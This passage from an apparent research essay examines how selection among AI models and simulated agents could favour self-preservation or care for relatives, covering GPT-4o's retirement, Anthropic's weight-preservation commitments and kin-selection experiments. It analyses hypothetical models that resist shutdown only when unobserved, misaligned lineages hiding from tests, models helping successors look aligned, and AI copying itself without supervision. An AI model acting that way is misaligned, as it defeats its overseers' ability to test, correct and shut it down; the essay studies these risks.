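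The developer also retrains the trait in every generation. Hendrycks's appendix gives Godfrey-Smith's more precise version of Lewontin's conditions, which requires successors to retain variation without "developmental bias". Training against shutdown avoidance is such a bias. It makes the last term of the Price equation, E(w Δz), negative, and a modest amount of training could easily outweigh a covariance as small as the one above. Training that rewards finishing tasks by any means would instead increase that term. In either case, training each model affects the trait more than choosing between models does.

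Choosing between versions matters more when training and testing never bring out self-preservation. Suppose that four of eight candidates accept shutdown, two resist it openly, and two resist it only when they believe nobody is checking. Testing removes the open resisters, so the hidden resisters' share rises from a quarter to a third. The candidates that accept shutdown still outnumber them two to one. But if the hidden resisters also complete slightly more tasks, the developer will tend to prefer them, and no test will counteract that preference. Events after release also select among versions, because users can reveal traits that the developer never measured.

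### The reversal over GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched by OpenAI in May 2024, is the best real example of a model's traits affecting its survival. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé sur les réseaux* (2026) reports that it returned after five days, while Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports less than 24 hours. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the protest. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, over a third described the model as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion.

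So GPT-4o's character kept it in use for longer, but these accounts attribute users' attachment to its warmth and flattery, not to any effort by the model to protect itself. Techzine reports that it answered mundane prompts with gushing praise, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said some users had never had anyone support them before. Hendrycks had predicted in 2023 that people would be outraged at suggestions to destroy charming AIs, and he counted charm as selfish behaviour. Boudry and Friederich compare such cases with cocker spaniels. It is simpler to say that people like a spaniel's floppy ears than that its genes use them to manipulate breeders.

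In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would end GPT-4o's six-month reprieve and remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. Clubic calculates that this was about 800,000 people. A petition with more than 20,000 signatures did not change the decision. Some business and education customers kept access until 3 April. OpenAI scheduled the oldest API version to end on 23 October and the last ones on 14 January 2027. In October, supporters were asking the company to publish the weights as an archive (凤凰网, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). Similar complaints followed in November, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

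OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including options for a warmer style. GPT-4o's warmth therefore contributed to its own spread, much as a heritable trait does, although it passed through the developers' decisions rather than through copied weights. OpenAI then gave those improvements as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, so the trait's spread to later models made the original model easier to remove.

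Otherwise, whether a model stays in ChatGPT seems to depend mostly on how much people use it. OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe o3 and GPT-4.5, two other models it retired in 2026, as older models "with limited usage". Selection for use can favour models that flatter users or make them emotionally dependent, but it favours a wish to survive only if that wish makes people use a model more.

### Anthropic's commitments

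Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to make retirement less final. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of any model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it has about future models, but the company does not promise to act on them.

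Anthropic gave four reasons. Some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and, most speculatively, retirement might matter to the models' welfare. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were broadly neutral about its retirement but included requests to standardise the interviews and give more help to users who would miss the model, and Anthropic did both.

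Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to paying users and, on request, through the API. In its interview the model said it was at peace with retirement, and added, "I deeply hope that my 'spark' will endure in some form". It also said it wanted to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit Anthropic to doing the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

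Anthropic's promise to keep model weights creates no selection, since it applies however a model behaves. Its treatment of Opus 3, however, depended partly on the model's behavior. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers loved its character, and the newsletter came from a preference it expressed. If developers routinely kept models that asked for things and then trained new models on their writing, a readiness to ask could become more common. But this is only one case, and Opus 3 did not ask to stay in service in the answers Anthropic published.

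In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom objects to part of the reasoning. He argues that if people adopt a policy because an AI might become dangerous without it, they should never have deployed that AI. He also imagines a released model that turns out to be extremely dangerous, for instance because it can help build biological weapons. Its developer might need to destroy the weights, since someone could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. This seems a good reason to add an exception to the promise, but a weaker reason to make no promise at all. An exception would also make the promise easier to believe.

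### Does retirement resemble death?

In evolution, death matters because it ends an individual's chances to reproduce. A retired model with preserved weights is more like a seed in storage, since its developer could run, copy or fine-tune it again, though most stored models will probably never have another descendant. A model could also have many descendants even after its developer deleted every copy, if other models had trained on its text.

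Whether a mind survives a model's retirement is a separate question. *Model weight preservation*, an essay responding to Anthropic's commitments, assumes for the sake of argument that a model has an associated welfare-bearing mind and asks what would allow that mind to continue existing. It compares weights with DNA. If someone stored your DNA and later used it to create happy people with your exact genes, you would not expect to wake up as one of them, and their happiness would not make up for your suffering.

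Comparing a model's weights to a person's DNA has an obvious weakness, because weights hold the model's psychology and DNA does not hold the person's. The essay replies that if a person had an exact double in a distant galaxy, in mind as well as genes, the double's existence would not help that person survive. But the double has no causal connection with the person, whereas a stored file of weights comes from the same chain of copying as the weights that were running. The reply shows that a mere duplicate isn't enough for survival, but does not settle whether a duplicate with the right history would be.

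What counts as survival also depends on what the mind is.

| If the mind is | Does keeping one copy of the weights preserve it? |
|---|---|
| The model, as a pattern that exists while some machine stores it | The pattern survives, but perhaps not what matters in survival |
| One piece of hardware running the weights | Only if the developer keeps that hardware |
| A single conversation, which may run on many machines | Probably not |
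| Anything that continues through copies it caused | Perhaps, but only along the line of copies that the developer keeps |

The essay reports estimates from three chatbots that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost under $100 a year, and that preserving every machine that runs it would cost a million to a hundred million times as much. Cheaper suggestions include keeping the first machine that held the weights, or having every conversation begin or end on one preserved machine. The essay also discusses the philosopher Mark Johnston's view that survival depends partly on what one identifies with. On this view, a model that identified with its whole lineage might survive the loss of any one copy. The essay expresses doubt that this works for stored weights alone.

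These distinctions affect behaviour as well as welfare. A promise to keep a model's weights will reassure it only if it regards those weights as what matters. If it identifies with the present conversation, the promise won't help, because the conversation will still end. Selection, however, favours a model that thinks of retirement as death over one that thinks of it as sleep only if the belief changes how much each contributes to later models.

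### Ending misaligned lineages on purpose

Developers could also try to use selection for safety. Under one proposal, they would train a varied population of models, check it repeatedly, and end any lineage whose members tended to become misaligned (to pursue aims the developers did not intend). They would develop new models only from the remaining lineages. Models that knew about this policy might then watch themselves and their successors for signs of misalignment, because they would have a stake in their lineage's future.

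The policy can filter out misaligned lineages only as well as its checks detect them. Suppose that half of 100 lineages are misaligned, and that a test passes every aligned lineage and catches 80 percent of the misaligned ones. That leaves 50 aligned lineages and 10 misaligned ones. If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, about two misaligned lineages remain. But if the ten passed because they hide their misalignment well, and the second test looks for the same signs, all ten remain. Further rounds would remove only lineages that hide it badly. Training many full-size models would also be very expensive, and selection would yield only a few bits of information per generation.

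The idea of a stake is harder to defend. Animals care for their young because neglectful ancestors left fewer descendants, not because they were told their line would otherwise die out. Telling a model about the policy gives it a motive only if it already wants its lineage to continue. A model that wants this could help its successors to look aligned, and would have a reason to favour its own lineage over a rival that was better for people. Threatening to end whole lineages would also undo some of the reassurance that Anthropic hopes to give by preserving weights.

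A version of the policy could select, in the evolutionary sense, for concern about successors. Models would need real influence over their successors, for instance by writing their training data, and developers would have to keep or end a line of models according to how those successors turned out. Dalibard and Jaderberg did something similar when they judged "parent" networks by how well their weights improved under a child group's settings. Such a process would pass the second test, because copying would depend on how a model treated its descendants. It would still be slow, and a developer who wanted models to produce aligned successors could use gradient descent to reward them for it directly, without ending any lines.

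All these plans assume that developers decide which models to copy. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if that control failed, AI systems could copy themselves without supervision, like domestic animals gone feral, and those best at avoiding removal would tend to spread. Anthropic has described experiments suggesting that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto devices such as televisions and smart ovens. Exact copies would give selection no variation to act on, so evolution would begin only when the copies differed in ways they passed on, for example because they retrained themselves or each other. Boudry and Friederich add that sufficiently intelligent systems might plan those changes, and the systems' goals would then replace the developer's as the standard for selection.

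## Can care for relatives evolve in simulated populations without being rewarded?

If AI systems copied themselves with inherited differences, helping could spread among them without being rewarded whenever it satisfied Hamilton's rule. Biologists find the rule hard to test exactly because they can rarely measure how much a helpful act reduces one animal's reproduction and increases another's. In a simulation, researchers can set relatedness, benefit and cost in advance and run hundreds of generations. Helping has evolved in several such simulations but not in others that differ in only one or two details. The failures are a better guide than the successes to what AI training would do.

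### Robots that give food away

The most exact test, *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011), used simulated versions of a small wheeled robot. Eight robots at a time were placed in an arena half a metre wide with eight pieces of food, which they delivered by pushing them to the arena's one white wall. Each robot was controlled by a neural network with 33 weights. Two outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept each piece it delivered or gave it away. A kept piece was worth c to the robot. If the robot gave the piece away, the other seven divided a benefit of b equally.

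Each robot scored points for the food it kept and for its share of the food that others gave away. It scored nothing for food it gave away, so giving food away could only lower its own score. A robot's chance of passing on its network to the next generation was proportional to its score, and copying introduced mutations.

Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning robots before they formed the groups.

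| Make-up of a group of eight | Relatedness |
|---|---|
| Eight clones | 1 |
| Seven clones and one other robot | 0.75 |
| Six clones and two different robots | 0.54 |
| Clones of three robots, in the proportions 3, 3 and 2 | 0.25 |
| Eight robots drawn at random | 0 |

Suppose a piece of food is worth 1 to a robot that keeps it and a total of 2, split equally, to the others if the robot gives it away. In a group of eight robots, seven of them clones, each clone has six copies of itself among its seven recipients, so a benefit of 12/7 goes to its copies. The eighth robot has no copies. The benefit to copies, averaged over all eight robots, is 1.5, which equals relatedness times benefit (0.75 × 2). A robot gives up only 1 by sharing, so the tendency to share should spread.

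Dividing Hamilton's rule by b gives r > c/b. The experiment combined the five levels of relatedness with five values of c/b. For each of the 25 combinations, 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots evolved for 500 generations. Sharing always became common when relatedness was greater than c/b and rare when it was smaller. When c/b was 0.01, the lowest value tested, sharing was very common at every positive level of relatedness and almost absent among unrelated robots.

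Relatedness rose in steps of about a quarter, so these results alone locate the threshold only roughly. The combinations where r equalled c/b give a more precise test, because the rule predicts no selection for or against sharing there, and the level of sharing should drift. As expected, the average level stayed close to its starting value of one-half, while separate populations ended up with very different levels. A standardised measure of the variation between populations was 0.204, compared with less than 0.02 when r was above or below the threshold.

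The result held even though the robots broke several assumptions of the simple version of the rule, such as that mutations have small effects. More than 40 percent of the test mutations changed foraging performance by over a quarter, and the effect of one mutation often depended on another. The result also did not depend on kin recognition. The robots looked alike, started in random positions and had no memory, so a generous robot gave to its whole group.

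The experiment by Waibel and colleagues is strong evidence for Hamilton's rule but weaker evidence that helping would arise in a less controlled setting. They built an output for sharing into every network and assembled the groups themselves. They also made the fitness losses and gains from sharing add up exactly, which rarely happens in nature.

### When helping takes skill

In an earlier experiment, robots in groups of ten could push small tokens alone for their own benefit, or work with at least one other robot to push large tokens that benefited all ten, according to *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to push the large ones.

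André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots that foraged in pairs and occasionally got stuck. A stuck robot could break free by itself, but did so five times faster if its partner came close and waited. The partner lost foraging time, and a robot's reproduction depended only on the food it gathered itself. The robots' 182 weights started at random values, so any tendency to rescue a partner had to evolve as a sequence of movements.

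The experiment's two conditions differed only in whether each robot's partner was a clone or unrelated. Rescue evolved when the partner was a clone. The best robots typically stopped foraging when they saw a stuck partner, and helped at about four times the rate expected by chance. When partners were unrelated, the best robots helped at about 15 percent of the chance rate, because they had evolved to avoid a stuck partner.

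André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots a memory of how often their partner had helped them. This allowed robots to return favours, but none of ten populations evolved to do so in 2,000 generations. Reciprocators did persist when the researchers bred them and added them to the population. But it took at least 15 mutations to turn a selfish robot into an efficient reciprocator, and the early ones made robots worse at foraging. Some became so attracted to their partner that they failed to eat. Among clones, by contrast, even a clumsy rescue can help the rescuer's genes spread, so selection can improve the behaviour step by step.

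Helping that evolved for relatives may not last among strangers. André and Nolfi started populations with robots that always helped, and paired them with unrelated partners. Selection quickly reduced the helping.

### Parents that feed their young

The robot experiments used a score to determine which networks reproduced. Taylor-Davies and colleagues used no such score, and their agents could starve. Their simulation starts with 2,000 agents, and allows up to 2,500, on a grid of 100 by 100 squares where plants regrow. Each agent has its own neural network. The initial agents' weights are random, and no agent's weights change during its life.

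An agent is born with 65 units of energy. It loses 0.1 at each step and another 1 whenever it does anything but rest. Eating a plant gives it 20. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero, and once it has 85 it can use 30 to produce one offspring, which receives its parent's weights with small random changes. The world never resets, so a lineage lasts only while its members keep finding food and reproducing. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) introduced this kind of simulation, and its agents tended to deplete their food greedily.

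A newborn that acts at every step runs out of energy after 60 steps unless it eats, and it cannot reproduce until it is 100 steps old. Any agent can feed a neighbour it is facing, which transfers one plant's worth of energy but does not help the feeder survive or reproduce. Agents see an area of 11 by 11 squares and can tell which agents in it are infants and which are their own offspring. The only other feature that helps kin selection is that newborns appear next to their parents.

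If feeding evolves through kin selection, there should be more of it when infants need it more. Taylor-Davies and colleagues made life harder for infants, but not for adults, in three ways: infants got less energy from each plant, their attempts to eat often failed, or their attempts to move often failed. They did 20 runs of 500,000 steps at each setting. They estimated the benefit of feeding from how much longer fed infants lived than unfed ones.

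They also needed to know whether parents singled out their own young, since an infant that can barely move will often be near its parent anyway. Their measure of selectivity was

selectivity = (share of feedings that went to the feeder's offspring) − (share of encounters in which the agent faced its offspring)

If 60 percent of feedings went to offspring, but agents were facing their offspring in 40 percent of encounters, selectivity would be 0.2.

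Parents fed more, and more selectively, where feeding brought a larger benefit. The benefit explained about 25 percent of the variation between runs in the logarithm of the amount of feeding, and about 12 percent in the logarithm of selectivity. Both relationships were statistically significant for each kind of hardship. Selectivity explained 71 percent of the variation in the amount of feeding. Kin selection predicts this link, because feeding that goes to strangers should not spread.

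The estimate of benefit is probably too high in every run, though not necessarily by the same amount. An infant that dies almost at once has little time to be fed, so fed infants would live longer on average even if the food did nothing. But the researchers chose the levels of hardship themselves, and separate runs without feeding confirmed that hardship lowered infant survival.

Two further sets of runs tested how help reached relatives. In one, agents could no longer tell which infants were their own. In the other, newborns appeared at random places on the grid. Both changes weakened the link between benefit and feeding, but scattering the newborns weakened it considerably more, so limited dispersal mattered more than kin recognition.

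The comparison isn't quite even, however, because scattering newborns also removes most opportunities to use kin recognition. An agent sees only 121 of the grid's 10,000 squares, so a parent usually won't see a newborn that appears at random. If only recognition is removed, a parent can still feed whichever infant is next to it, and that infant will often be its own.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues estimate the relatedness of parent and offspring as 0.98, which is 1 minus the size of a typical mutation. But the true value also depends on how similar the rest of the population is. They note that a full test of Hamilton's rule would need to measure genetic similarity between agents. Their experiment shows that parental feeding can evolve without a score that rewards it, but not how closely it follows the rule.

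These parents are altruistic in the biologists' sense, but calling their behaviour care would overstate it. Their networks have no memory and cannot learn. A parent responds to an infant in front of it much as the robots responded to a stuck partner, and nothing indicates that it has a goal for the infant's future.

### Evolved motives in Cleanup and Harvest

Evolution can act on what learning agents find rewarding instead of directly on their behaviour. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) combined reinforcement learning with population-based training to see whether concern for others would evolve. They trained 50 agents, with five playing in each game.

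The games are social dilemmas. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody cleans a polluted water supply elsewhere. Each apple is worth 1 point to the player who picks it, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare, so picking too many destroys the supply. Players can also fine one another, which lowers their own score by 1 and the target's by 50.

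Each agent learned from the sum of two rewards:

total reward = own reward in the game + u(recent rewards of all five players)

Here u is the output of a tiny neural network, the reward network, whose weights were adjusted by evolution. Depending on those weights, other players' success can raise the agent's reward, lower it or leave it unchanged. An agent's fitness counted only its apples, minus fines and their costs, so a reward network could not spread just by producing large rewards.

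| Who plays together | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | None | Total reward near 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random players | One per agent, selected on the agent's own score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Players with similar records of cooperation | None | No better than random players without one |
| Players with similar records of cooperation | One per agent, selected on the agent's own score | Very high in both games |
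| Random players | One shared by all five, selected on the group's total | Very high in both games |

A simple example shows why random matching fails. Suppose an agent misses out on 3 apples while cleaning, but its work lets each of the five players, including itself, pick 2 more. The group gains 7 apples, but the cleaner loses 1 while each of the others gains 2. A reward network that makes an agent clean therefore lowers that agent's rank in the population, and the training program eventually replaces it with a copy of a free-rider. Hamilton's rule predicts this result when relatedness is zero.

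Assortative matching changes who benefits from cleaning. The program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In the example, a group of five cleaners gains 7 apples each and a group of five free-riders gains nothing, so cleaning raises an agent's fitness. Matching did not help without reward networks, which let selection change the agents' motives, probably because each agent's learning kept pushing it back towards collecting apples for itself.

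Wang and colleagues call this a greenbeard strategy, with cooperation itself as the mark. Hamilton's rule can still describe the result, because two matched cooperators count as related for the trait they share, even if they have no recent common ancestor. But kin selection in the strict sense works through shared ancestry, and here a program sorted the agents by their behavior. The mark was unusually reliable in Cleanup, where the program counted each agent's cleaning steps. In Harvest, the program ranked agents as cooperative if they collected less than the group's average, which would also include agents that were bad at finding apples.

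Shared reward networks worked without any sorting. For each game, the program drew one reward network from a separate population and gave it to all five players. The fitness of each policy network was still its own player's score, but the fitness of the reward network was the group's total. In the example, a reward network that encourages cleaning raises its fitness by 7 apples per bout, even though the cleaner loses one.

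The program copies the reward network that all five players share, according to how well the whole group does. This isn't kin selection either, because no player's network spreads as a result of that player helping a relative. The outcome is the same as if the players had a relatedness of 1 for the reward network, but the designers achieved this by changing what fitness measures. Wang and colleagues took the idea from theories of group selection. They point out that it doesn't match the usual case, because policy networks keep changing the reward network they are paired with, and they suggest that a shared reward network may be more like a cultural norm that spreads with the success of groups.

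The motive that evolved in Cleanup comes closer to care than anything in the other experiments. The shared network made other players' rewards rewarding in themselves, so an agent could learn to clean with no expected benefit in return. In Harvest, the network evolved a more complicated response, perhaps because players there also had to discourage one another from overpicking. Selection can therefore give a learning agent a concern for others, at least in the thin sense that it learns to pursue their success among other goals.

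This required every agent to know exactly what the others had earned. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) lets agents use estimates instead in versions of the same games. But its social preferences are part of the design, as are most of those that *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists in its survey of work on Cleanup, such as an extra reward for influencing what others do. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier language models in open-ended versions of both games. None fully resolved either dilemma, and one agent reasoned that it could leave the cleaning to others.

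### Larger worlds and programs that copy themselves

Simulations without a score have since become much larger. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved populations of over 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network, on grids of up to a million squares. The agents evolved to forage by sight, make long trips inland for food and kill other agents, whose bodies they could then eat. Some of these behaviours appeared reliably only in the larger worlds, so when a behaviour fails to evolve in a small simulation, the simulation's size may be partly responsible.

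We can learn more about predation than about care from Bejjani and colleagues' much larger simulation. Parental feeding could not evolve in it because no action lets one agent give food to another. Parents pass resources to each newborn, but the rules fix the amount. Agents inherit a colour that others can see, which might let them recognise relatives, though the researchers do not report this happening.

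*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) challenges the importance of kinship more strongly. Its simulation starts with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code. Programs meet in pairs and can read and overwrite each other, and some evolve to copy themselves onto their partners. Each instruction uses energy, and a program with more energy runs faster.

One instruction lets a program steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of the stolen energy is wasted. In a typical exchange, each program receives 24 units of energy and uses 11 on an efficient copying routine, which leaves a gain of 13. If only one program steals 16 units, it gains 25.8 and its victim loses 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8. A program therefore gains more by stealing whatever its partner does, but both gain more when neither steals than when both do.

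Yet stealing became rare even when partners met at random and could not remember one another. In a variant that made stealing easier to evolve, thieves averaged between 8 and 31 percent of the population, depending on how much they took. Jha and colleagues explain that heavy theft leaves thieves short of the energy they need to finish copying themselves, while programs that don't steal build up reserves.

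Kinship may still be part of the explanation, because a program that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself immediately has a relative beside it. Jha and colleagues varied the order of events in a simplified model. When programs interacted first and the energy they gained determined which one copied itself, programs that stole energy took over. When copying came first, the winner overwrote its partner before either could steal, so every program interacted with its own copy. Cooperation won in that case, as Hamilton's rule would predict for clones. But cooperation also won when programs interacted first and the one that had more energy before the interaction then copied itself, so partners don't have to be kin when they interact for cooperation to win.

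"Cooperation" here means only that a program does not steal. Such a program still reproduces by overwriting another, which is not much like care. In harsher conditions, where some places supplied much more energy than others, randomly mixed populations remained simple and poor in energy, while programs that interacted only with their neighbours evolved into complex copiers that did not steal.

Researchers have long disputed whether spatial structure can favour altruism without making neighbours relatives. Why Evolution Is True's *How does altruism evolve?* (2020) reports that Kay, Keller and Lehmann reviewed the published models and concluded that it cannot. The programs that refrain from stealing do not refute this conclusion, because restraint that also preserves a program's own energy need not be altruism.

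### Who counts as kin

Kin recognition can make simulated agents less cooperative towards non-relatives. In *Dynamics of heuristics selection for cooperative behavior*, Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020) evolved rules for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their 1,024 agents at first judged partners by past conduct. When the agents could also sense how genetically similar a partner was, overall cooperation hardly changed but depended heavily on similarity. Most of these agents would defect in a single game with an unrelated stranger, whereas agents without this sense were likely to cooperate.

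How broadly organisms define kin also matters for the evolution of self-sacrifice. *Suicidal selection* studied programmed cell death in Avida, a world of self-copying digital organisms, and concluded that this readiness to die for relatives can evolve solely through kin selection. If organisms treat even distant relations as kin, cheats that lack the trait share the benefits, but if they accept only near-identical copies, they exclude mutants that still carry it.

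Some recent simulations start with agents that already have the dispositions evolution would have to explain. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) assigned moral types to agents run by language models. Parents with a kin-focused type fed their offspring first, and in extreme cases sacrificed nearly all their own health points. This shows that a language model can act out parental devotion when instructed to. Such simulations can also compare how well each type survives, but they don't show that devotion would arise among agents that started without it.

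### What ordinary training lacks

Helping became more common in the robot and parenting experiments because three conditions held at once. Networks differed in an inherited tendency to help, help went disproportionately to networks that shared that tendency, and receiving help let a network leave more copies of itself. Wang and colleagues met these conditions by sorting agents or by copying reward networks according to the group's success.

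| Process | Do inherited differences exist? | Does help reach others with the same trait? | Does being helped lead to more copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on one network | No | No other network is present | No |
| Population-based training on solo tasks | Yes | No, the networks never meet | No |
| Several agents learning by reward | Not unless the program also copies agents | Sometimes | No, it changes the recipient's behaviour |
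| Many running copies of one language model | No | Yes, if copies work together | No |

The condition most often missing is reproduction that depends on being helped. It is missing even when several agents learn together and help raises the recipient's reward, because reinforcement learning uses reward differently from natural selection. Suppose two agents run identical weights, and one gives up 1 unit of reward so that the other gains 3. Under natural selection, the recipient's extra offspring would inherit its entire network, including the tendency to help that it shares with the helper, so the tendency would gain 3 copies for each one it lost.

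In reinforcement learning, if each agent learns from its own reward, the helper's loss makes helping less likely. The recipient's gain reinforces whatever the recipient was doing when the help arrived, which might have been just standing still. Both updates change the same weights, but neither teaches the agents to help. So agents can be perfect clones, work side by side and benefit greatly from one another's sacrifices, and still learn to be selfish.

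Evolution strategies would behave more like natural selection here if the program scored each altered version of a model as a team of its own copies. Choosing between candidate models by their teams' results would have a similar effect. A designer using ordinary reinforcement learning can instead add the recipient's gain to the helper's reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* does this by rewarding an agent for each living relative, in proportion to their genetic similarity.

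## What happens when relatedness enters the reward?

Reinforcement learning can teach agents to help one another if the training program credits each act of help with what the recipient gained. This crediting matters much more than whether the agents are copies of one another. In a simple game, the same two copies of an agent learn to cooperate under one way of assigning credit and to defect under another.

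### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two copies of one network play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. With p₁ and p₂ as the players' probabilities of cooperating, the first player's expected reward is

R₁ = 3p₂ − p₁

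Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action only with the reward of the player that took it. The slope of R₁ with respect to p₁ is −1, as is the slope of R₂ with respect to p₂, so a network that plays both players learns to defect against itself.

But p₁ and p₂ are always equal, because both come from the same weights. Writing p for both gives

R₁ = 3p − p = 2p

which has a slope of +2, so a program that used this slope would teach the network to cooperate. The two programs differ very little. After each game, the ordinary one uses the first player's reward to adjust the probability of the first player's action. The other uses that reward to adjust the probabilities of both players' actions.

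Natural selection agrees with the second program, since among networks that play only against their own clones, cooperators score 2 and defectors score 0.

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. In any symmetric game, updating both copies to increase one player's reward has the same effect as training them on the sum of their rewards, because identical copies have the same expected reward, which is half of the total. In a game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the total never changes, so this kind of training has no effect. Aghajohari and colleagues added it to another method because agents trained only against self-interested opponents tended to exploit those opponents and didn't learn to cooperate with copies of themselves.

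### Language models that play themselves

Repeating the game lets players reward cooperation and punish defection, but it doesn't reliably lead them to cooperate. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports that agents playing against themselves failed to find a strategy that sustains cooperation, even with very favourable payoffs. Such strategies were available, including tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move.

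In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO to play against themselves in three games. Each player learned from its own reward, and every model ended up playing greedily in every game, despite having learned social norms from human text.

In one of the games, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the players must talk to find out who values the coins more. The trained models told each other the truth, but then each claimed all the coins. The rules split the coins equally in that case, which gives an average of 27.5 per player per round. When Piche and colleagues instead rewarded each player with the sum of both rewards, a Qwen model learned to let the player who valued the coins more take them, and it averaged 49.9 out of a possible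 50.

But this cooperative model did badly against a greedy one, earning 17.5 to its opponent's 50.6, even though both descended from the same Qwen base model. In training it had played only with copies of itself. Unconditional cooperation works well among copies, so training never rewarded it for telling cooperative partners from greedy ones.

Piche and colleagues also tried Advantage Alignment, which favours actions that benefit the partner when the agent's recent rewards have been better than expected, and actions that harm the partner when they have been worse. The resulting models averaged 41.6 when playing themselves and lost only narrowly to greedy ones, 26.2 to 30.0, though two of eight training runs still produced greedy play. This is a form of reciprocity, because it depends on how the game has gone and not on who shares the agent's weights.

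### Credit that nobody intended

A program can also accidentally assign credit for helping. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied agents that play a Prisoner's Dilemma against their own past selves. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The researchers set the learning algorithm to ignore future rewards, so the agents should have defected, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

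When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, agents often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 at each step, and one that always defects gets −1/2, so the program ranks consistent cooperators higher and copies their weights, even though each act of cooperation lowers the immediate reward.

Krueger and colleagues then moved the agents between several instances of the game after every step. An agent that cooperated still gave up reward, but the benefit now went to whichever agent arrived next. Cooperation fell almost to its level without copying. Hamilton's rule also predicts that cooperation will fall when help that used to go to individuals sharing the helper's heritable trait goes to random members of the population instead.

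Unintended credit can arise without a population. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings. In three of five runs, a single agent cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated before, so the benefit of the earlier act arrives with the later one, and the algorithm credits the later act. An agent can therefore learn to help its future self even when its designers have tried to make it pursue only immediate reward.

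### A reward for surviving genes

Abrantes and colleagues made help for relatives part of the reward on purpose. They gave every simulated agent a list of genes, which served only as labels, and defined the kinship of agents i and j as the fraction of positions at which their genes match:

k(i, j) = matching positions ÷ all positions

At each step that agent i survives, it receives the sum of its kinship with every living agent, including itself:

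reward = Σ k(i, j), over all agents j now alive

When it dies, at time T, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that live on:

final reward = Σ γ^(t−T) × (the sum of k(i, j) over all agents j alive at time t), for every t from T onwards

Dying can be worth more to an agent here than surviving, whereas the end of an ordinary episode is worth zero. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent has four living clones. If all five survive indefinitely, the agent gets a reward of 5 per step, which is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. If its death would let the family grow to six others, dying is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60.

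Calculating the final reward exactly would mean continuing the simulation after every death. In a world that can feed 100 agents, getting within 0.1 of the right value would take 88 more steps. The program instead averages the surviving relatives' estimates of their future reward, giving closer kin more weight. If no relatives survive, the final reward is zero.

The main experiment took place on a grid of 50 by 50 squares with limited food. Five founders each had a different gene, and offspring inherited it unchanged, so any two agents were either clones or entirely unrelated. Agents could have offspring between the ages of 5 and 40 and died by 50. They could also attack a neighbour, and an agent that killed another took half of its food. Training went through four stages:

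1. The agents learned to survive and to attack members of other families.
2. They became good enough at finding food to reproduce. The population grew quickly, relatives met more often, and violence within families reached its peak.
3. They began to spare their relatives while still attacking others, and the average lifespan rose to its highest level.
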